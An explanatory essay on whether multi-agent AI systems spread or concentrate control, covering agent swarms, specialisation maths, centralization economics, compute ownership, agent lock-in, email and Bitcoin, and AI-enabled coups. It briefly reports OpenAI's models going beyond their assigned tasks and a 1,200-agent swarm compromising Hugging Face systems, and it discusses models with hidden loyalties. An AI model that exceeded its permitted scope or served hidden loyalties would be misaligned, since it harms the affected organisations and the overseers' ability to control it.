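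The size of the bond needed to deter cheating depends on how often inspection catches it. Suppose an agent can make $100 by cutting corners, and an AI judge catches one case in five. The bond must exceed $500 for cheating to lose money on average. If the judge has the same blind spots as the agent and catches only one case in fifty, the bond must exceed $5,000, which might keep honest small firms out of the market.

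Safety checks also take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They also recommend several layers of protection, but these work well only if they don't fail together. Most of these measures still need development, and the market needs an operator who can't abuse that position.

### Specialists or copies?

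Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider a later stage, when individual agents already match people. They think a group of such agents could become an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large organisations of people, either through a market, as in the patchwork, or under central direction. At the extreme, every member could be a copy of one base agent. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to everyone, but an AI executive perhaps could.

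The patchwork depends on agents with complementary skills, while a group of copies depends mainly on coordination. People specialise because nobody has time to do or learn everything. Genewein and colleagues write that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Copies of a model have less reason to specialise, since each already has all the model's skills. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The agents may differ only in their prompts, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

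They leave open whether identical models can achieve more than that. The physics swarm is some evidence that they can, since its best design combined changes that different copies of one model had found. The copies had the same training, so the useful variety came from what each had tried.

### A proof that many beat one

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a mathematical argument that groups of specialists learn better than a single model. One part of it concerns compromise. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *θ*. Its error on task A is *θ*², which is lowest at 0, and its error on task B is (*θ* − 4)², which is lowest at 4. Two specialists can both reach zero error. A single setting for both tasks does best at *θ* = 2, with an error of 4 on each. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap. With many tasks and parameters, the penalty is roughly

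Σ (*α*ₖ/2) (*θ* − *θ*ₖ)ᵀ *H*ₖ (*θ* − *θ*ₖ), summed over every task *k*,

where *α*ₖ is the task's share of the work, *θ*ₖ is its best setting and *H*ₖ measures how sharply errors grow around that setting.

The other part is that dividing a problem among specialists can reduce the data needed. Covering a line at intervals of a tenth of its length takes about 10 examples, a square takes 100 and a ten-dimensional space takes 10 billion. Reaching an error of *ε* in *D* dimensions takes about *ε*⁻ᴰ examples. If the problem divides into *K* tasks of *d* dimensions each, the specialists need about (*K*/*ε*)ᵈ. With five two-dimensional tasks and an error of 0.1, they need about (5/0.1)² = 2,500 examples instead of 10 billion.

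These results hold only when tasks divide cleanly and have little in common, and the router nearly always picks the right specialist. Liao and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. If tasks share 80% of their structure, the penalty for compromise falls to about a fifth, and if they share all of it, the specialists' advantage disappears. Routers also make more mistakes as the number of specialists grows, so the best number lies between very few and very many.

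The most important assumption is that the single model has no structure of its own. Liao and colleagues define real data as lying in small regions of the larger space, but their calculation requires the single model to learn the whole space. A simple program that answers each question by finding the most similar known example would need examples only in those regions, so it would not need 10 billion either. The Average Trap also disappears if a model can tell the tasks apart and use *θ* = 0 for one and *θ* = 4 for the other. The data argument also assumes a model large enough to fit all its training examples, so it would not have to compromise between tasks on those examples.

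A large general model can therefore meet the favourable assumptions internally. Many already do something similar with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many subnetworks. Liao and colleagues treat this as a special case of their result, but note that agents can also reason in many steps, use tools and form more complicated networks. However, one general model can also reason in steps and use tools, and copies of it can fill every position in a network. The mathematics is a reason to build AI with specialised parts, but those parts could all belong to one model.

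For networks of agents, the result also depends on errors not growing as they pass from one agent to the next. If each of ten agents increases the error it receives by 50%, the final error is about 58 times the original, but if each halves it, only about a thousandth remains. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend checks after long chains and before critical decisions. They blame many failures on poor design, and describe most current frameworks as fixed pipelines built on human assumptions.

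### The forecasts in 2026

Pipelines of that kind have done badly in several recent experiments. Shen and colleagues' team designs wasted more steps than a single agent, and Wang and colleagues' teams did better with a forum than with a manager. The physics swarm had no assigned roles, and the s³ teams learned their own rule for broadcasting numbers. These results favour Ngo's expectation that learned organisation would beat divisions of labour designed by people.

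Human design still matters, though. An orchestrator helped with financial questions, and a named safety lead made software teams safer. Even Park and colleagues' teams, which had no manager, followed rules that people had written. Designers seem to be giving up assigning each agent's job in advance, while still writing rules for how agents share their work.

Specialised tools have spread at the same time, as Drexler expected. The physics swarm relied on a program that calculated energy gaps, and OpenAI's agents wrote a version of the Navier–Stokes proof for a proof checker. Tomašev and colleagues point to common standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, that let agents find and use outside tools and data. Cheaper models are also used, for example in Cursor's tests, where they wrote code following a stronger model's plan.

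Drexler was therefore right that advanced AI would work through many components, and that AI could speed up its own development without a single agent rewriting itself. He was wrong to expect mostly specialised systems, as he has acknowledged. Keeping services bounded has also proved difficult, as OpenAI found in July when its models went beyond their assigned tasks in security tests.

Gwern's prediction that people would want AI that acts and Ngo's argument that shared faculties favour general models have both held up well. Ngo's prediction about the overseer also has some support. The small models in SwarmBench did far better under a strong orchestrator than under a small one, which suggests that combining services well requires broad ability. Ngo's larger worry was that the overseer would pursue open-ended goals of its own, and this result doesn't show that it will.

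The most capable AI so far consists of many copies of one general model, equipped with specialised tools. This most closely matches the groups of copies that Genewein and colleagues describe, although much of it was already visible when they wrote in 2026. The patchwork forecast has been right about the spread of cheaper agents and common standards. Its main claim, that a group of weaker, complementary agents can do what no frontier model can across many subjects, has not yet been borne out. The closest result in these experiments came from teams of a small open-weight model, which roughly kept pace with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost, but those teams were also copies of one model.

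## Does dividing the work also divide the control?

If the most capable AI consists of many copies of one model, you can't tell much about who controls the agents by counting them. When OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents were working together, according to the newsletter Pathways AI. They shared a message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages. An agent became a leader mostly by finding something useful and telling the others. No single agent was in charge, but all of them ran on OpenAI's models.

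### Leaders, principals and providers

Pathways AI classifies swarms by how many agents make the high-level decisions, how many people or organisations give instructions, and how many companies' models take part. It puts the July swarm in the second row below. The same criteria also apply to the systems in earlier experiments.

| System | Leaders | Principals | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager and nine workers, all copies of one model | One | One | One |
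| OpenAI's swarm in July 2026 | Many | Arguably one | One |
| GPT-5.4 directing small models from six companies | One | One | Several |
| A coordinator sharing out computing among 16 researchers | One | Many | One |
| A professor's Claude agent and the assistants' GPT agents arranging a meeting | Many | Many | Two |

A leader decides what the group tries next, but the provider chooses the model the agents run on and can retrain, restrict or switch off all of them at once. A swarm with a thousand leaders can therefore depend on one company as completely as a single chatbot does. Control can also be lost without anyone else gaining it, as happened in July.

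Having many principals doesn't necessarily spread control either. The coordinator takes requests from all 16 researchers, but whoever writes its instructions decides whose request comes first.

A hospital that rents a closed model depends on its provider both to run the model and to supply new versions. With an open-weight model, the hospital runs the model itself and depends on the company that trained it only for new versions.

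### Local knowledge and local ownership

People usually expect control to stay dispersed because local knowledge is hard to collect in one place, which is also one of the reasons behind patchwork AGI. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI undermines it.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. First, the three parties agree on who will own the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income using the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party what it adds, on average, to the groups that could form. Each manager can work alone or with headquarters, but the two managers can't work together without headquarters.

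Ownership matters because it determines what each party could do if they fell out. A manager who owned her café could carry on without headquarters, so her extra effort would improve her fallback as well as the joint income. If headquarters owned the café, she would have no fallback.

Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only her own café. Two other numbers determine the result:

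- *λ*, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more that effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- *α*, local autonomy, is the share of *v* that the manager could still produce alone.

Under the formula, the manager gets one-sixth of what her effort adds when she is paired with headquarters and half of what it adds when she is alone. She also gets a third of what it adds when all three cooperate, but the table omits this share because it is the same whoever owns the cafés. The table uses example values of *v* = $60, *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 2.

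| Arrangement | From the pair | From working alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés | *v*/6 | *αv*/2 | $16 |
| Headquarters owns them, but the knowledge stays with the managers | *v*/6 | 0 | $10 |
| Headquarters owns both the cafés and the knowledge | *λv*/6 | 0 | $20 |

The second row shows Hayek's world, where a café is useless without its manager's knowledge. If headquarters falls out with one manager, owning her café doesn't help headquarters work with the other, so the multiplier never applies. Local ownership gives the managers a stronger incentive to invest without changing headquarters' incentive, so it produces more in total.

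In the third row, AI has turned the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own. A sales record and a forecasting program might now predict which flavours will sell better than someone behind the counter could. Central ownership then gives the manager the stronger incentive when *λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

At a local autonomy of 0.2, the multiplier has to exceed 1.6. Headquarters itself always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership can be the better arrangement even below this threshold.

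Headquarters must also be able to keep track of everything it owns. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose fifty hospitals each have a local autonomy of 0.2. If a head office can follow ten of them, coordination has to make effort six times as productive before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets the head office follow all fifty, coordination only has to make effort about 1.2 times as productive.

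The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured *λ* or *α* for these hospitals, and AI could change *α* too. Suppose an open-weight model gives a small clinic the purchasing, scheduling and accounting skills that once required a head office. If that raises its autonomy from 0.2 to 0.6, the two-manager threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could also flow outwards from headquarters in this way. They still expect central control to prevail where local operations depend heavily on each other, partly because communicating through a centre takes fewer links. Fifty hospitals that all deal with one another need 50 × 49 = 2,450 one-way links, compared with 50 links to a centre.

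### From cookie shops to AI

Most of the early evidence for centralization comes from shops. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to instruct each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters, rather than in the stores, came to decide what each store would stock.

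According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, companies that invested more in information technology tended to grow larger.

This evidence fits the model but doesn't test its claim about advanced AI. Most of the changes happened before language models existed, and cheaper transport or easier access to finance could also have favoured large chains. The Mrs. Fields system is the most direct evidence, because it moved particular decisions from the stores to headquarters.

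Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions local:

- Some knowledge may resist recording, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face. Rare cases also leave little data to learn from.
- Distance causes delay. A vehicle on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and a trading program may have only milliseconds to act.
- No contract between AI systems can cover every event, so agents on the spot may need the authority to respond to surprises.
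- Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing can require separate owners or human decisions. People may also simply want a human judge or therapist.

They expect the technical limits to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. But a government can keep the legal limits in place even where central control would be more efficient.

Pathways AI reaches a similar conclusion from the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, in which a company grows until organising one more task internally costs more than buying it from someone else. Agents should reduce both costs, so in principle companies could shrink. But large companies may gain an advantage if their agents learn on the job. Each department could train its own copy of a model during the day, and the company could average the copies' weights overnight, a method that often preserves much of what each copy learned.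 Competitors would rarely pool their weights this way, since doing so might reveal their secrets. This is a forecast, because nobody has yet shown that such learning works reliably across a whole company.

### Who holds the computing power?

Running any large swarm takes chips, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The five American companies have kept buying, with $230 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

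The companies that build the best-known models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes where the developers got that computing power.

| Developer | Computing power used (million H100s) | Main source |
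|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Mostly its own data centres |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation, and the five labs together used about 6.1 million of them, or 38%. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and advertisements, or did scientific work.

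That share could rise quickly. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and both kept up that pace, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that chip production could support such growth for long without an economic transformation.

A company that trains its model on rented chips gives the chips' owner some power over it. The effect on users depends on whether they need every company involved or can choose among them, because a company can veto the service only if users have no alternative to it. Suppose a hospital's agent needs a model company, a cloud company and an app store, and each has a 10% chance of cutting the hospital off in a given year. If they act independently, the hospital has a 27% chance of losing its agent that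 year (1 − 0.9³). If it could instead get the whole service from any of three such companies, it would lose the agent only if all three refused, a chance of 0.1%.

The alternatives must also be independent of one another. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 26%, 19% and 16% of the cloud market (ABC Color, *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %*, 2026), so customers can choose among them. But all three are American, and more than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An order from the US government could affect all three companies at once.

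Fewer organisations have their own machines to fall back on. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* reports that companies' private data centres fell from 56% of the world's capacity in 2018 to 32% at the end of 2025. These figures cover all kinds of computing, not only AI.

According to an essay from the research organisation RAND, attention to leading companies misses much of what is happening, because millions of models and agents have already spread beyond anyone's control and together form a distributed superintelligence. The claim about control is well founded for open-weight models, although people who download one still need chips to run it. Experiments so far have not shown that these models and agents form a superintelligence.

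### Agents that are hard to leave

Control could also concentrate among the companies whose agents act for ordinary people. By November 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft all offered personal agents for tasks such as buying products, sending emails and making reservations. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that people will find these agents much harder to leave than chatbots. Someone who switches chatbots loses little, but an agent may have learned its user's preferences over years and have access to their bank, calendar, email and social media accounts.

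Suppose a rival agent is worth $5 a month more to a user, but switching takes ten hours of setting up accounts and explaining preferences. If the user values that time at $20 an hour, switching costs $200 and takes 40 months to pay off. If the user could transfer the agent's memory and permissions in one hour, switching would pay off in four months. The existing provider can therefore keep a customer despite offering a worse product, as long as switching stays difficult.

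Large platforms have another advantage because they can put agents in products people already use. Google includes its Gemini models in Search and Android, Meta puts its Muse agent in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft adds Copilot to Office. A company that controls a platform can also restrict rival agents' access to it. If most people relied on a few agents, those agents' owners could charge sellers high commissions, steer purchases or collect private data. The agent would formally act for the user, but the user would have little way to tell whose interests it was serving.

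von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, accepts that the market is still competitive. The warning is a prediction from earlier digital markets, and he gives no measurements of how many users are locked in. He proposes several remedies:

| Remedy | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Competition rules | Stop platform owners from favouring their own agents |
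| Interoperability | Let people switch easily between services |
| Ban on invasive surveillance | Limit the private information agents can gather |
| Duty to the user | Require an agent to put its user's interests before its owner's |

Interoperability would need open protocols, which are public rules that let anyone's software exchange data with anyone else's. Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that the bodies that write such rules can help prevent centralization, but that their ability to do so is limited. Email, which has run on open protocols for decades, supports both points.

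### What happened to email

Email has no central operator. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues explain in *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021) that the owner of each internet domain (such as a university's web address) publishes an MX record, which names the server that accepts its mail. A sender's server looks up the record and delivers the message there. The owner can run that server, as organisations historically did, or pay any company to run it, and other people's mail still arrives.

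Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted the records of the million most popular domains. The 2019 figure comes from an earlier study by Jukka Ruohonen.

| | Domains running their own mail server | Domains using Google or Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 44.6% | – |
| November 2019 | – | About 24% |
| July 2026 | 22.4% | 38.6% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the list of popular domains changed and Ruohonen used a slightly looser count. A record can also disguise who handles the mail. For UC San Diego's *Who’s got your mail?*, Liu and colleagues contacted a server that one company's record listed under the company's own domain, and Google's system answered. Their method checks for this, and it gives Google and Microsoft a higher combined share, which also rose. The paper puts Google at 28.5% and Microsoft at 10.8% in June 2021,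 together about five points more than in 2017.

Less popular websites rely somewhat less on Google and Microsoft for mail. In August 2025, the two companies handled mail for 30% of all websites, compared with 41% of the top million (W3Techs, 2025).

Email could become concentrated among large providers without any change to its protocol. A large provider can spread the cost of security, spam filtering and repairs over millions of customers. Its size also makes it harder for others to run independent servers, because a new server has to get its messages past the large providers' filters. Berezin notes that small operators struggle with this, and a reader who ran servers for family members replied that Google usually marked their mail as spam. As more people give up their own servers, the remaining independent operators have even less influence over what counts as acceptable mail.

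Email's open protocol still lets a domain owner who is unhappy with Google change the domain's mail record, move the stored mail and keep every address, though someone with a gmail.com address can't take it to another company. For personal agents, the equivalent would be an identity and a memory that belong to the user and work with any provider. Users could then leave a provider, but judging by email, many would still choose one of the two largest companies.

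Bitcoin has had a related problem, even though its designers built it to work without a central authority. Many miners do the computing, but most join pools that share the income, and the pool usually chooses which transactions go into each block. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) found that the two largest pools had less than 30% of the computing power in May 2017 and more than 55% in December 2023. Their share has since fallen to about 46%, according to mid-2026 figures in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

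Counting pools by name can also make control look more divided than it is. Several smaller pools appeared to pass on work from AntPool, the second largest, under their own names. If AntPool chose the transactions for all of them, it controlled about 40% of the network in 2024. A market of agents could have the same problem if a hundred brands all sent their requests to one model.

### When nobody can refuse

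Email and Bitcoin still depend on many people who can object, resign or move elsewhere. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection from governments and armies, because a leader seeking to seize power illegally could use loyal AI systems in place of people who might refuse to help.

Having more agents doesn't restore the protection. Suppose a plan fails if even one of 100 officials refuses to take part, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The plan succeeds only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If 100 copies of one model replace the officials and all respond in the same way, with the same 5% chance of refusing, the plan succeeds 95% of the time. Real officials influence one another, and a plan can often survive one refusal, so the true difference would be smaller. But copies of a model share far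 more than colleagues do, and a leader might be able to retrain them after a refusal.

A provider could train its models to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the lost protection. However, the provider would decide what counts as illegal, and its leaders might make secret exceptions. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, giving several parties access to the strongest systems, and having governments buy critical systems from independent providers. With several providers, one company's hidden instruction wouldn't affect every agent. These measures still require people with enough authority to enforce them, and people who have lost their jobs to AI have less authority.

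### What would disperse control?

A distributed design would need to meet several conditions at once:

- No single party can stop or alter everyone's agents.
- Users can leave and take their agent's memory, identity and permissions with them.
- Running an independent system is cheap and reliable enough that many people actually do it.
- The separate owners don't all depend on the same model, supplier or government.
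- Local knowledge stays under local control, even when the owners share what they have learned from it.
- People keep enough essential jobs, and enough authority in them, to refuse an order.

The fifty hospitals could meet some of these conditions by downloading a model, but not all of them.

| Condition | Fifty hospitals rent one closed model | Each runs the same open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
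| No one can alter every agent | Not met | Met for the current version |
| Easy to leave | Only if the provider lets them transfer the memory | Mostly met, since the memory is on their own computers |
| Independence is affordable | Not tested, since the provider runs everything | Depends on the hardware and staff each can afford |
| No common dependence | Not met | Partly met, since the copies share errors and a source of updates |
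| Local control of knowledge | Depends on the contract | Met, unless they hand the records to a central body |
| People can refuse | Depends on staffing | Depends on staffing |

Teams made up of copies of a small open-weight model can now roughly match a frontier model at equal cost on some tasks. This makes the approach more affordable, but the hospitals would still depend on someone to release the next model.

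Some of these conditions also make others harder to meet. Hospitals that never share anything keep their independence, but each hospital's agent would learn only from that hospital's patients. If they combine their models' training, all of them could benefit, but whoever combines it could alter every hospital's agent. The hospitals could jointly own that step and require, for example, 34 of the fifty to approve each new version. Any hospital that objected could keep running the old version if it still had the computers and staff.
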